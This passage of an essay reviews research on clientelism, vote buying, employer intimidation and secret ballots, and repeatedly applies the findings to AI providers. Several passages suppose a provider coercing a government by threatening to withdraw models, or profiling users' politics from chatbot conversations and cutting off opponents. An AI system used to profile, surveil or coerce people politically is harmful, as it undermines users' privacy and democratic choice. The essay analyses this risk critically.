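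In March 2012, a large electronics factory in the Russian city of Ryazan declared the Sunday of the presidential election a working day. It ordered employees to get absentee ballots and vote at work, and news reports said it had threatened to dismiss anyone who didn't vote for Vladimir Putin. According to Frye, Reuter and Szakonyi in *Vote Brokers, Clientelist Appeals, and Voter Turnout in Russia*, such pressure was common, and this case was unusual because managers put the order on factory letterhead and it leaked to the press.

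*Hitting Them With Carrots*, by the same three researchers, measured pressure from employers with a list experiment on 1,600 Russians, the method Oliveros used with Argentine municipal workers. Respondents were randomly split into two groups, and only one group's list included pressure from an employer. If that group reported an average of 2.17 items and the other reported 2.00, about 17% of the people given the item must have experienced such pressure.

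Seventeen percent of employed respondents faced intimidation by their employers. In towns dominated by a single company, the share was 44%, yet active monitoring of employees' behavior was less common there. The researchers argue that an employer with less leverage has to back up its threats by checking on people. A worker in a company town who loses her job may have to leave to find another, so she has good reason to comply even if she thinks the factory probably won't find out.

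The previous section's extension of Stokes's game also implies that a patron needs less monitoring when clients have poor alternatives, but other explanations fit the Russian figures. If most voters in a town work at one factory, its managers can learn their workers' turnout from the town's published results, so they have little need to monitor individuals. List experiments are also imprecise. With 1,600 people split evenly into two groups, and answers that typically vary by about one item, the margin of error is around ten percentage points either way. It is wider for company towns, where fewer of the respondents live. The 44% is therefore more reliable as evidence that intimidation was more common in those towns than as a measure of exactly how common it was.

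Isabela Mares, Aurelian Muntean and Tsveta Petrova found a similar connection in Romania and Bulgaria, where pressure on workers at election time was more common in places with few employers. Evidence from three post-communist countries, including Russia, is a narrow basis for a general rule, but the finding doesn't depend on one government's methods.

Frye and colleagues tested whether the pressure works by asking 4,200 Russians in October 2014 how they would respond to appeals to vote. They varied who made the appeal and which threat or gift, if any, came with it. Respondents were more willing to turn out for an employer than for a party activist or a local official. Employers can do more damage than either, deal with their workers every day, and often know about their social lives. Threats also worked better than gifts, but a threat against the individual did only slightly better than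 an offer of money and worse than a plain request to vote. The most effective threat was to punish the whole workplace if turnout among its staff was low.

A patron who threatens a whole workplace needs to know only its total vote, and the workers have a reason to watch each other. Stokes notes that rival parties in India once got similar information by emptying ballot boxes and counting the votes several times during election day, until a 1994 reform outlawed the practice. An AI provider could make a similar threat against a government. If it warned that a country would lose access to its best models unless parliament rejected a bill, it could check the result in the next day's newspaper. Legislators who wanted to vote for the bill would face pressure from every ministry and company that used the models.

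The closest equivalent of a company town would be a country whose hospitals, tax office and banks all ran on one supplier's AI. The comparison holds only if the government's alternatives to its supplier are as bad as a Russian factory worker's alternatives to her factory. But a government can at least try to build or buy a replacement, and has time to do so if the supplier gives any warning, whereas a worker can't take over the factory or persuade other towns to open one for her.

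### The case against monitoring

Many political scientists now think the field has paid too much attention to monitoring. Hicken, whose earlier review described how brokers and clients deal with each other, returned to the subject in 2020 with another political scientist, Noah Nathan. They found surprisingly little evidence in recent studies that parties check how individuals vote and punish those who vote for someone else. Many of those studies also described politicians who handed out benefits knowing that recipients could vote as they liked. Hicken and Nathan concluded that clientelism doesn't need monitoring, and that scholars had been trying to solve a problem that doesn't stop politicians from using it.

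Golden reviews several studies that support them. One found that brokers don't know how the people around them vote, and another that parties don't choose brokers with the social and political ties the theory requires. In a third, voters chose among several brokers and had more freedom than the theory allows. Researchers have documented parties getting around the secret ballot directly, for example by asking voters to photograph their ballots, but Golden doubts that a party could organise this on a large scale over many elections.

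The objection is old. Golden quotes Judith Chubb, who studied southern Italy in the early 1980s and found that people increasingly took a party's pasta and then voted as they pleased. The parties knew this but kept giving out pasta. Many of the urban poor saw no difference between the parties, so a kilo of pasta was as good a reason as any to choose one.

A party can benefit from such handouts even if most recipients ignore them. If a bag of food costs €5 and one recipient in five votes for the party only because of it, the party pays €25 for each extra vote, which may be cheaper than posters or television. But the party doesn't control these voters, who lose nothing if they change their minds next time. If most clientelism works this way, it offers an AI provider a way to be popular but much less power to make demands.

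Scholars who argue that parties monitor voters have some good replies. One is that a successful threat leaves few punishments to observe. In Stokes's model, clients who believe the threat comply, so the party never has to punish them. But this doesn't explain why researchers haven't found more of the workers, lists and instructions that a party would need to check on thousands of voters.

### When belief is enough

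A stronger reply is that voters may obey a party that can't see their votes if they believe it can. Ascencio and Chang (2024), in *Does vote buying undermine confidence in ballot secrecy?*, argue that the offer of a gift can itself create this belief. A voter doesn't know whether the local party can find out how she votes, but she reasons that a party without that ability would be wasting its money on gifts. When a broker offers her one, she concludes that the party probably can find out. In the version of their model where gifts have this effect, only parties that can monitor voters offer them, so her conclusion is correct.

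A survey experiment with 1,043 Mexicans tested whether an offer of goods makes people think a party's broker can discover their vote. Participants imagined that they supported one of two leading candidates. Half read that a broker for the other side had offered them goods, and half read that he hadn't. Among those who read that there was no offer, 40.5% said the broker was not at all likely to be able to discover their vote, compared with 34% of those who read that there was one. The share who thought it very likely was 11.8% without the offer and 16.3% with it. These differences are modest, but they came from one sentence about an imaginary broker. A real broker might have more effect, or less if people already know him. In African survey data on real offers, 66% of people who had never been offered a gift thought it not at all likely that powerful people could find out how they voted, compared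 with 53% of those who had often been offered one. But the parties may have chosen people who already doubted the ballot's secrecy.

Justesen, Bøttkjær and colleagues, in *Vote buying, beliefs, and the secret ballot*, looked at how people vote when they doubt that their ballot is secret. After South Africa's 2016 municipal elections, they asked voters whether the governing party, the ANC, had offered them anything. Those who had received an offer were more likely to vote for the ANC, but mainly if they had such doubts, and the offer made comparatively little difference among people who trusted the ballot. The researchers took account of which party people normally supported. They calculated that any hidden factor behind the result would need to be much more strongly tied to both gifts and votes than everything they had measured, though they couldn't rule one out.

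A patron can easily make voters believe that their votes are monitored, but that belief is fragile. A public campaign that convinced voters that the ballot is secret would remove it without changing how anyone counts the votes. Users of an AI system are in a weaker position than voters because they have no equivalent of the voting booth. A company can promise that no one looks at their conversations, but users usually can't check.

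### Other reasons why clients stay loyal

Some clients return a favour because they think it is right to. Golden describes several studies that explain vote buying by norms of reciprocity. Duarte, who studies political brokers, describes them as people who know a community and match favours to its households. A broker could use that knowledge to pick out the neighbours who feel bound by a gift, and would then have no need to check on them.

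Voters may also learn something about a candidate from handouts. In *Money for Votes*, a study of African elections, Kramon (2017) argues that giving out money during a campaign makes politicians' promises of later help more believable. A voter may support the candidate because she expects him to look after people like her. Nobody has to know how she voted, and she may vote for him even if someone else got the money.

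Other clients, like the Argentine municipal employees in the previous section, need no watching because their own jobs depend on the patron's survival.

Golden warns that published studies probably make vote buying look more common than it is, because researchers tend to choose places where handouts are easy to find. In surveys that asked people directly, the share who reported an offer for their vote ranged from 2% in Nicaragua to 40% in Kenya and Uganda. She also suggests that a bag of food before an election may matter much less than jobs and welfare payments that continue between elections. If so, the weak evidence for monitoring handouts doesn't settle how patrons control people who depend on them all year round, who resemble the users of an AI service more closely than people who get a handout before an election.

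Gratitude or admiration could bring an AI provider political support even from people who would be fine without its service, but wouldn't give it anything to threaten them with. To make demands its clients disliked, it would still need a way to tell who had refused. Clients whose own survival depends on the provider's will defend it without being monitored, but only against dangers that threaten them too.

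### From party workers to databases

Venezuela's government has already moved part of the broker's work onto computers. In 2017 it introduced the Carnet de la Patria, or "fatherland card", an identity card for getting subsidised food and other benefits. Angus Berwick of Reuters reported in *How ZTE helps Venezuela create China-style social control* (2018) that the Chinese company ZTE helped build the database behind the card, which held details of people's families, incomes, medical histories, state benefits and party membership, and whether they had voted. During the 2018 presidential election, government supporters set up tents near polling stations where voters could have their cards scanned.

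The scan showed that a person had come to vote but not whom she had chosen. It was still useful to the government in that election because the main opposition parties had called for a boycott, so turning up was itself a sign of compliance. The card also linked a record of political behaviour to a record of benefits, which an Argentine party worker had to do from memory. It is much harder to establish how often officials cut off people who hadn't scanned their cards. As in South Africa, people who need the food may comply without knowing whether they would lose it otherwise.

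A company that runs a chatbot can learn much more than whether somebody voted. People ask it to explain a ballot measure, draft a letter to a legislator, or help them write a speech for a union meeting. Even if they never mention politics, their writing reveals a lot about them. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave language models posts by real Reddit users and asked for facts such as the users' location, income and sex. The best model's first guess was right up to 85% of the time, at about a hundredth of the cost of human investigators and 240 times as fast.

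Those facts didn't include politics, which Petter Törnberg (2023) tested more directly in *ChatGPT-4 Outperforms Experts and Crowd Workers in Annotating Political Twitter Messages with Zero-Shot Learning*. The model read single posts by American politicians and identified each author's party more accurately than experts or paid annotators did. Politicians write to advertise their party, so ordinary people should be harder to classify from one message. But a chatbot's owner may have years of messages from each person. Both studies used models that are now several generations old.

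King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, read the privacy policies of six American AI developers. All six appeared to train their models on users' conversations by default, and some kept the conversations indefinitely. Training on conversations is very different from keeping a political file on each user, and the policies aren't evidence that any company keeps such files. But a future owner or government that wanted them might be able to build them from stored conversations. If a ministry runs a downloaded model on its own computers, the developer doesn't receive its conversations.

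### What automated monitoring would change

The most obvious change an AI would bring is in the cost of monitoring. Stokes asks why every party doesn't build a machine like the Peronists', and suggests that monitors work best when they live among the people they watch. In a middle-class area, the party would have to hire middle-class monitors, who want more money. Software doesn't need to live near the people it watches, so it could monitor lawyers and civil servants as cheaply as farm labourers. An AI provider would therefore have less reason than a party to concentrate on the poor.

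An automated system could also cover many more people. The worker in Villa Mercedes knew roughly forty voters, so a party that wanted to watch a million would need 25,000 workers like her. Each would have her own friends and grudges, and any of them could talk to a journalist. An automated system might need only a small staff, which would make it easier to keep secret than the order from the Ryazan factory. It would also have no brokers who might refuse to go along.

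The weakness of this kind of monitoring is false accusations. Suppose a system is right about 85% of people, whichever side they are on, and a provider applies it to a million users, 100,000 of whom oppose the provider's favoured party. It will correctly flag 85,000 opponents, but also 135,000 people who don't oppose the party. If the provider punished everyone flagged, most of those punished would be wrongly accused, which would give everyone else less reason to avoid opposing the party.

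Stokes's game can show how much this matters, with one addition that isn't in her paper. Let $f$ be the chance, in each round, that the patron wrongly and permanently cuts off a client who complied. The share of the benefit that the patron can turn into obedience becomes

$$\lambda_f = \frac{\beta\,(p-f)}{1-\beta+\beta p}$$

The previous section assumed that the provider never punished anyone by mistake. On that assumption, a provider in daily contact with its clients could catch only one defection in a hundred and still turn 0.91 of the benefit into obedience. If it also wrongly cut off one loyal client in two hundred each day, the figure would fall to 0.45. At one in a hundred it would fall to zero, because obeying would no longer protect clients from being cut off. Frequent contact makes up for missed defections but not for false accusations, because each contact is another chance to accuse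 a loyal client.

A provider could reduce these errors by acting only when it was nearly certain, or by having people check the results, which would bring back some of the cost. Unlike the Argentine worker, it would also risk making its information less reliable by using it. The information is good because users speak freely, which they do because they don't expect political consequences. To influence their behaviour, the provider would have to let them know that there were some. Users who knew this could keep quiet about politics, or start praising the provider's favourite party to their chatbot, much as Brazilians hang a mayor's flag on the house.

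## Field experiments on benefits, loyalty and independence

If people who got food from a party also vote for it, the food may have won them over, or the party may have given it to people who already supported it. Surveys seldom show which. Researchers can get much closer to an answer by assigning a benefit at random, or by finding a case where it was assigned almost at random. Some have tested whether receiving a benefit makes people loyal to the politician who provides it. Others have given people something that makes them need the politician less, then measured whether their support changed.

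### Campaign promises in Benin

Before Benin's presidential election of March 2001, four candidates let a political scientist decide what their campaigners would promise in certain villages (Wantchekon 2003, *Clientelism and Voting Behavior*). The parties agreed partly because the experiment took place mostly in their strongholds, where it was unlikely to change the result. In each of eight districts, one village heard only promises of favours for the village or its region, and another heard only national policies. The other villages in the district heard the usual mixture and served as the comparison. Pairs made up of a party activist and a research assistant campaigned in the villages for three months.

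Saka Lafia was the only candidate from the Bariba ethnic group. In the village of Tissierou, his campaigners promised that he would build schools, hospitals and roads in the region and hire more Bariba people into the public administration. The next day, in Alafiarou, they promised that he would reform schools and health care nationwide, fight corruption, and bring peace between ethnic groups.

On average, the candidates won 84% of the vote in the villages that heard local promises, 74% in the comparison villages and 69% in those that heard national policies. The last figure is low largely because of Lafia's district of Perere, where he won 81% in Tissierou but only 25% in Alafiarou. Without Perere, the three averages are 85%, 77% and 75%, so local promises still did best, but national policies did only two points worse than the comparison villages. With only eight villages for each message,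 one unusual village can change the average substantially.

Men and women also responded differently. In the north, 50% of the women who heard the national message voted for the candidate, compared with 24% of the men. Wantchekon suggests that women had less to gain from patronage, since they held only 18% of low-level public jobs. Many rural women also traded between regions, so they may have known more about the rest of the country.

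Nobody in the experiment received anything before voting, and the campaigners promised schools and jobs to a whole area without asking any individual for a vote in return. In the local message, they also reminded voters that the candidate was one of them. The results are good evidence that people like promises aimed at them, but little evidence about whether a candidate could have made those people do something they disliked.

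An incumbent can turn a promise into something closer to a threat. If he promises a district five government jobs and fills two before the election, voters know they could lose those two if he is defeated. A half-built road also gives him something to withhold. In the months before the 2001 vote, local representatives of the governing parties said openly that whether new town halls, roads and schools were finished would depend on the result.

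### People who return favours

Political parties in rural Paraguay hire respected villagers as brokers. *Vote-Buying and Reciprocity* (Finan and Schechter, 2011) tested whether these brokers favour people who feel bound to return a gift.

Finan and Schechter measured people's sense of obligation with a game that villagers had played in 2002. One player received 8,000 guaraníes, about $1.60, and could send some of it to an anonymous second player. The researchers tripled whatever the first player sent, and the second player chose how much to give back. Some people are generous to everyone, so Finan and Schechter compared the share each person returned after generous treatment with the share returned after stingy treatment. They rated people with a larger gap between the two as more reciprocal.

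In 2007, the researchers asked villagers about the previous year's local elections. About a quarter said that a party had offered them money, food, medicine or something similar for their vote. For 140 people, the researchers had both this answer and a result from the game. Those who were one standard deviation more reciprocal than average were about 10 percentage points more likely to have received an offer, an increase of more than 40%. The offers can't have caused the reciprocity, because the game was played four years before they were made. Wealth, education, party loyalty and social connections didn't explain the link either, though some other trait that goes with reciprocity might.

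It is less clear how the brokers recognised these people. The 38 brokers the researchers interviewed had lived in their villages for 39 years on average and could name 84% of the other villagers' spouses. They were much worse at judging character. When they guessed how much each villager would give away in another game, the correlation between their guesses and the real amounts was only 0.08, where 1 would be a perfect match. Perhaps they remembered who had returned favours before.

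The brokers were no more likely to approach people who doubted that the ballot was secret, which suggests that they relied on voters' conscience more than their fear. In South Africa, as the previous section described, gifts were associated with votes mainly among people who had such doubts, so parties may rely on different motives in different places. The evidence that reciprocal Paraguayans repaid the party is thin. They were more likely to vote for the party whose gift they had accepted, but this result comes from 22 people.

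### Cash paid by rule

Governments can also win support with benefits that they hand out by formula. After Uruguay's severe economic crisis of 2001 and 2002, the government started a cash programme called PANES for poor households. It gave each household a score and used a cut-off to decide who qualified. Households just on either side of a cut-off like this are very similar except that only some of them get the money, so comparing them is almost as good as an experiment. Manacorda, Miguel and Vigorito (2011), in *Government Transfers and Political Support*, made this comparison using a sample of 2,232 families, according to a summary by Ribeiro (2020), *How do transfer policies affect support for the Government?*

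Recipients were 11 to 13 percentage points more likely than non-recipients to prefer the current government to the previous one, and the effect lasted after the programme ended. Manacorda and colleagues think voters who knew little about politics used the programme to judge what their politicians were like. Finan and Schechter see the same result as a sign of reciprocity, because voters who cared only about their own income would have had little reason to stay loyal once the payments stopped.

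Studies of Mexico disagree about whether such programmes win votes. The political scientist Ana De La O concluded in 2013 that Progresa, the rule-based cash programme for poor mothers, had helped the governing party. In *Do Nonpartisan Programmatic Policies Have Partisan Electoral Effects?*, Imai, King and Velasco Rivera (2020) analysed two large randomised experiments, including the Progresa rollout De La O had studied, and found no effect on support for the party in power. They also questioned why voters would credit a party for spending it couldn't direct and its main rivals had voted for.

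Uruguayans may have found it easier than Mexicans to tell which politicians to thank, because they were comparing the government that had created their programme with the one before it. The wider evidence is just as divided. *How incumbent politicians respond to the enactment of a programmatic policy* lists studies in which such benefits increased support for the government, others in which they didn't, and a few in which support fell, so a politician can't count on gratitude for a benefit that people receive by right.

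### Telling gratitude from control

Whether voters are grateful for past help or afraid of losing future help matters most when a mayor asks them for something they don't want to give. A grateful voter can decide she has already returned the favor, but one who is afraid has to keep doing what he asks for as long as she needs his help.

Kramon (2019), in *The Local Politics of Social Protection*, bases the distinction on what recipients expect. A politician who favours a supporter has control over her only if she believes that she would lose the benefit by changing sides. Kramon surveyed officials in 112 of Kenya's 290 constituencies about three national cash programmes, and found that most places followed the official rules, even though Kenya has a reputation for clientelism. Local politicians had particular trouble interfering where people knew who ran the programmes and how to qualify.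 (The officials ran the programmes themselves, so they had a reason to report that they followed the rules.)

Researchers can also look at what happens when the politician can no longer withdraw help. Uruguayans who still preferred the government after their payments ended can't have been afraid of losing those payments, though some may have hoped for new ones. Researchers can also give people a different source of help. If their support for the politician then falls, at least part of it must have come from needing his help.

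### Water tanks in northeastern Brazil

In 2012, northeastern Brazil was in its worst drought for fifty years. Many poor rural families had no piped water, and when they ran out of water or someone fell ill, they often turned to a local politician. In *Vulnerability and Clientelism*, Bobonis, Gertler and colleagues (2022) found that 21% of the people they surveyed had asked a candidate for a private favour during that year's local election. A third of the requests were for health care and a quarter were for water. The candidates granted about half of all requests.

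The researchers arranged for some of these families to get their own water tanks. Each reinforced concrete tank held 16,000 litres and collected rain from the roof through a gutter. It could also store water delivered by truck. A tank cost about $1,000 to build, but the families paid nothing. An international development agency provided the money, and ASA, a Brazilian non-profit network, built the tanks. Local politicians had no say in who got one. If the mayor had handed out the tanks, families might have felt indebted to him.

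The trial covered 1,308 households in 425 neighbourhood clusters across 40 municipalities. Neighbours often share water, so the researchers randomly chose whole clusters. They assigned tanks to 615 households in 189 clusters and none to the 693 households in the other 236.

By the end of 2012, only 68% of the households in the tank group had a tank, and 20% of the comparison group had got one elsewhere. A year later, after the federal government had put more money into building tanks, the figures were 91% and 65%. The researchers still compared everyone in one group with everyone in the other, regardless of who had a tank. This keeps the comparison fair but understates the effect of a tank on a family that gets one.

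People in the tank group reported fewer symptoms of depression and better health, but they were no wealthier. The trial therefore tested what happens when poor people become less vulnerable while remaining poor.

The effects were largest among likely clients, whom the researchers identified as the 18% of the sample who had talked to a local politician at least once a month before the campaign began. The table gives the effect of being in the tank group, in percentage points.

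| Behaviour | Everyone | Likely clients | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked a politician for a private favour | −3.0 | −10.9 | −1.2 |
| Asked for a private favour other than water | −2.7 | −7.2 | −1.6 |
| Voted for the incumbent mayor | −10.1 | −27 | −5 |

In the comparison group, 17.7% of people made a request in a given year, so a 3.0-point fall is a 17% reduction. Likely clients made more requests to begin with, and theirs fell by 38%. The effects on other people are too small to distinguish from zero.

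People with a water tank asked for less water, and also for less of everything else. A family that stays healthier and spends less on water may need less help with medicine. The effect was about the same size in 2013, when there was no local election, so it wasn't just a reaction to the campaign.

### Tracing the votes

The ballot in Brazil is secret, so the researchers couldn't find out how any individual had voted. But election officials assign each voter to a specific electronic voting machine, and the electoral court publishes the results for each machine. The interviewers recorded the machine number of 85% of the people they spoke to, checking it against voter cards where they could.

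Several voting machines usually stand in the same school. Suppose two of them each serve five people from the trial, and by chance four of the five on one machine are in the tank group but only one of the five on the other. If tanks made no difference, the mayor should do about equally well on both. The researchers made this comparison across 909 machines in the 21 municipalities where the mayor was running again. For each additional person in the tank group, the mayor received 0.10 fewer votes, the challengers received 0.10 more, and turnout didn't change.

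This is where the 10.1 points in the table come from. The effect on any one machine is very small, 0.3 votes out of roughly 260 in the example, so the estimate is imprecise. Its standard error is 5.8 points, so the data are also compatible with a true effect of 2 points or 20. The 27-point estimate for likely clients is even less precise. When the researchers added municipalities where the mayor wasn't running but an ally was, the effect was 7.6 points.

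The estimated size of the effect also depends on an adjustment for people outside the survey. A tank could change the votes of relatives who weren't at home for the interview, or of neighbours who shared the water. Counting these votes as those of the people surveyed would make the effect look too large, so the researchers estimated how many such relatives and neighbours used each voting machine and adjusted for them. The mayors' loss of votes is statistically significant with or without this adjustment.

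Votes fell more than requests did. Bobonis and colleagues explain this by comparing patronage to insurance, with the client's vote as the premium and a request for help as a claim. Clients give their votes more often than they ask for help, so votes fall more when they no longer need the insurance.

### Other explanations for the lost votes

The researchers also used the drought as a test. When a municipality had one standard deviation less rain than usual, requests for private favours rose by 2.3 points, or 13%. In 2012, people in drier places were also more likely to put up a candidate's flag or wear his sticker. These results fit the idea that people turn to politicians when they are in need, but rain is a less precise test than the tanks because a drought affects everyone in a municipality, including the politicians. People in drier places also reported more offers of campaign handouts.

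The tanks reduced requests by about the same amount whether or not rain was short. This result fits the insurance idea less well, because insurance should matter most in bad times. The researchers point out that a tank is useful in both conditions, since it collects rain in a wet year and stores deliveries in a dry one. Because tanks gave families more water as well as a steadier supply, the trial can't separate their effects.

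The evidence counts against several explanations for the mayors' lost votes that are unrelated to dependence. Families with tanks got as many campaign visits and handouts as the others, so mayors don't seem to have neglected them. The president's party doesn't seem to have taken the credit for the tanks, since its candidates for mayor gained nothing. Families with tanks rated the mayor's honesty and competence no lower, which suggests they didn't blame him for leaving the job to a charity. In games like the one in Paraguay, they were also no less inclined to return a favour.

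That last finding makes it unlikely that the tanks changed people's general sense of obligation. They may still have felt less grateful to the mayor in particular because they had received less from him, as the share of likely clients who asked for a favour and got it fell by 6.2 points. The trial is good evidence that support for mayors depended partly on need, but it doesn't show how much of that support came from fear of losing future help and how much from gratitude for recent help.

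### A second team checks the trial

In *A Comment on "Vulnerability and Clientelism" (2022)*, Ma, Montpetit and Nordstrom (2023) reanalysed the data and reproduced all four main results tables, but had more doubts about the evidence that clientelism explained the results. When they counted only people who talked to a politician every week or every day as likely clients, the difference between clients and other people was no longer statistically significant.

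*Response to "A Comment on Vulnerability and Clientelism (2022)"* (Bobonis, Gertler and colleagues, 2023) argues that the stricter definitions left too few people to study. The survey included 490 people who talked to a politician at least monthly but only 98 who did so daily. The stricter definitions also put people with monthly contact, many of them probably clients, in the group that was supposed to contain no clients. When the original team separated the groups, requests fell by 16.3 points among people with monthly but not weekly contact, and by 7.5 points among those with weekly contact or more. Ma and colleagues had already seen a reply from the team and called it convincing.

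The reply answers the statistical objection. But if frequent conversations are a sign of dependence, the people who talked to politicians most should have changed the most, and the estimates suggest they changed less. The gap between 16.3 and 7.5 could be due to chance. Some of the most frequent talkers may also have been the politician's friends, relatives or campaign workers, who would have stayed in touch whether or not they needed water. The finding that tanks reduced requests and votes for mayors is therefore better supported than the finding that they did so by freeing clients from dependence.

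### Grants in Uganda and audits in Brazil

An experiment in Uganda supports the same conclusion as the tank experiment. The economists Christopher Blattman, Mathilde Emeriau and Nathan Fiala studied an anti-poverty programme in which the government gave people grants. Recipients' support for the opposition rose, which is the opposite of what we would expect if benefits simply made people loyal to whoever provided them. The economists suggest that people who can support themselves feel free to back the opposition openly, because they have less to lose. Recipients may still have felt grateful to the government, but their independence seems to have mattered more.

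Unlike a bag of food at election time, a grant that someone has already spent on tools or training keeps producing income, and the government can't easily take it back.

Clientelism can also weaken because the patron has less to offer. From 2003 to 2015, Brazil's federal government chose municipalities in televised lotteries and sent teams of 10 to 15 auditors to check how they had spent federal money. *Does Combating Corruption Reduce Clientelism?* (Bobonis, Gertler and colleagues, 2023) compared audited and unaudited municipalities using a larger version of the water-tank survey. In the unaudited municipalities, 5.9% of people had received a gift during a campaign visit in 2012. Audits reduced this by 3.0 percentage points, or about half. Requests for private favours fell by 21%, and requests that politicians granted fell by 44%. Politicians still promised gifts as often as before.

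People in audited places also talked to politicians less and expected less in return from the councillor they had voted for. But the effect on requests faded. Audits during the latest mayoral term reduced them by 4.9 points, while earlier audits had little effect.

These figures come from only 15 audited municipalities, and they are surprisingly large. Other economists have estimated that an audit reduced later corruption by 8%, which seems a small change to have halved campaign gifts. Politicians may have stopped giving gifts because they feared getting caught, even where they still had the money.

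A tank gives a poor family water, but an audit only makes the mayor less willing or able to help, and the family may still have nowhere else to go. Bobonis and colleagues estimate that audits saved R$355,000 a year in each municipality by reducing corruption and cut gifts to voters by about R$85,000. Residents as a whole could therefore have benefited, provided that the money saved went into services they used, but a family that lost the mayor's help with medicine might not have.

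### Owned tools and revocable services

A mayor who arranges water deliveries can leave a house off next month's list, but he can't take back a tank that somebody else built. A family with a tank still needs deliveries. In 2012, families in the tank group received about 4,000 litres by truck in the driest municipalities and 1,750 in the wettest. But a full tank gives a family time to find another supplier or wait for rain. If four people each use 20 litres a day, it lasts 200 days.

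The trial measured the effect of a small change in dependence. The researchers built an average of 14 tanks per municipality of about 49,000 people, so mayors had no reason to change their politics. If every poor family had received a tank, some mayors might have offered other favours and others competed on better public services. Mayors might also have tried to block the tanks, as landlords in Maharashtra seem to have blocked public work.

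The tanks also replaced only one thing that people wanted from politicians. A provider that supplied someone's income, medical care and legal advice could threaten to withdraw them all together, and none of these experiments tested what happens when a client can replace only one part of such a bundle. The experiments didn't test power outside elections either. A villager with a tank could vote against the mayor in secret, but a government agency's defiance is usually public, so the agency might need to be much more independent before it took that risk.

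For AI, these results suggest that who controls a tool after delivery matters more than how useful it is. A downloaded model on a village clinic's own computer is like the tank, while online access to the same model is like the mayor's water deliveries, even if both give the same medical advice. An online service could also free people from one patron while tying them to another. A farmer who uses a chatbot to apply for her pension no longer needs a councillor to contact the pension office for her, but she now needs the company that runs the chatbot. If she then votes against the councillor, her vote shows that she has become independent of him, but it doesn't measure how much she depends on the company.

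## How patronage systems have ended

The water tanks reduced mayors' influence over a few families in each town. Patronage has also declined across whole countries, usually over decades and from several causes at once, which are hard to separate. The best evidence comes from reforms that took effect on a known date, or in some places long before others.

### Landlords who lost sight of the vote

Until 1958, each Chilean party issued its own ballot papers, so a farm worker who wanted to vote Socialist had to ask for the Socialist ballot, often in front of his employer. Only people who could read and write could register, so landlords taught their workers to sign their names, then went to the polls with them.

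Landlords had the most control over the inquilinos, who lived and worked permanently on the estate. Baland and Robinson (2006) explain in *Land and Power* why an employer could get these workers' votes cheaply. A landlord who can't watch his workers all day pays them more than they could earn elsewhere, so that they will work hard to keep the job. He can then use the threat of dismissal to control their votes too, at little extra cost. A party can therefore get rural votes more cheaply by dealing with the landlord than with independent farmers, who have no such job to lose.

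An AI provider could likewise attach a political condition to its service without offering customers any special favour, because those who get far more from the service than they pay for it already have something to lose.

On 31 May 1958, Chile adopted a single official ballot that listed every party. Baland and Robinson compared the parliamentary elections of 1957 and 1965 in 246 of the country's 295 municipalities. The vote share of the right-wing parties, which the landowners supported, fell by 16.2 percentage points in municipalities with fewer inquilinos (resident estate workers) than the median, and by 30.3 points in those with more. The gap of 14.1 points is a rough estimate of how much the landlords' control had added to the right's vote share in the second group.

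A more detailed analysis found a similar pattern. Before the reform, the right's vote share was about 6 percentage points higher in municipalities where inquilinos' share of the electorate was one standard deviation (14 percentage points) higher. By 1965 this advantage had disappeared, and inquilinos appeared to vote like other farm workers.

These estimates depend on assumptions about how many inquilinos had registered, since nobody recorded voters' occupations. They also become less certain if the analysis allows each province its own trend. The Christian Democrats, founded in 1957, grew quickly in the 1960s and appealed to rural voters, so they might have won over many inquilinos even without the reform. In 1961, three years after the reform, the change was smaller and harder to distinguish from chance.

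Land prices provide a separate test. If an estate came with its workers' votes, buyers should have paid more for it, and its price should have fallen once landlords could no longer deliver those votes. Baland and Robinson (2012), in *The Political Value of Land*, collected prices from around the time of the reform. Prices fell by about 26% where inquilinos were common, according to the abstract as quoted by the economist Bellemare. The new ballot did not change the land itself, so this is good evidence that buyers had been paying partly for control over votes.

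Baland and Robinson point out that a secret ballot doesn't protect people who join a union or march in a demonstration, which a landlord could still see. A chatbot user could get privacy similar to a voting booth's by running a model on her own computer, but a ministry does most of its work in public.

### Machines that outlived the secret ballot

Official secret ballots, which American states introduced between 1889 and 1896, seem to have weakened patronage but did not end it. Stokes and colleagues find that turnout fell sharply after 1896, especially among poor and rural voters, some of whom had probably been voting for the money. But about twenty years after the reform, an investigation in Adams County, Ohio, found 1,679 people, or 26% of the county's voters, who admitted taking payment for their votes. City machines lasted even longer, until the 1950s in Philadelphia and the mid-1970s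 in Chicago.

The machines survived partly because they had jobs to give out. Jersey City's machine had 20,000 jobs in a city of 120,000 voters, and it told the workers to bring in the votes of their families and friends. If each worker voted for the machine and brought in two more votes, it had 60,000 votes, half of the total, before campaigning for any others. Its local organisers in immigrant neighbourhoods also knew a great deal about the people they helped, much as party agents did in small towns.

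Britain's secret ballot of 1872 had a similarly limited effect. Before it, officials recorded each vote openly. At Stafford, where electors voted in alphabetical order over several days, people whose names began with S or W could charge the most for their votes in a close race. After the reform, a bribe bought only a chance of a vote. In one documented case the price fell from £5 to 5 shillings, a twentieth of what it had been, and some voters took money from more than one candidate. Yet formal complaints of corruption fell sharply only after Parliament passed a much stricter law in 1883, from an average of 67 per election between 1832 and 1880 to nine between 1885 and 1900.

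One plausible reason the secret ballot did so much more in Chile is that an inquilino kept his job whoever won the election. Once his landlord couldn't see his vote, he had nothing to fear from voting Socialist. A city worker in New Jersey might lose her job if the machine lost, so she had a reason to support it even in secret, like the Argentine municipal employees whom Oliveros studied.

Privacy would therefore protect an ordinary AI subscriber well against a provider that wanted to control her vote, but it would do much less for someone whose access depended on which party was in office.

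### Richer voters and unreliable brokers

Stokes and colleagues trace the end of vote buying in Britain to industrialisation, which made voters richer and more numerous. A family with steady wages has less need for a bribe. But economic growth also led to pressure for a wider franchise, and each extension brought in poorer voters. Bribery increased after the Reform Act of 1832, because landowners who had commanded the votes in small boroughs now had to buy them. Rising incomes probably outweighed the effect of the wider franchise only towards the end of the century.

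Meanwhile, the electorate grew from 435,000 in 1830 to 4.4 million in 1888. Bribing ten times as many people costs roughly ten times as much and takes far more agents, whereas a speech costs a candidate the same however many people read it in the newspaper. By 1900, candidates spent about a quarter as much per vote as they had at the mid-century peak. Agents received nearly 30% of candidates' spending in 1885 but less than 10% half a century later.

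Candidates had other reasons to dislike their agents, who were expensive and often dishonest, and whom they usually had to pay with their own money. Leaders of both main parties supported the 1883 law, which capped campaign spending and banned paid canvassers. In the United States, too, party leaders backed the official ballot partly to take control away from local bosses, some of whom had charged candidates a fee to appear on the party's ballot papers.

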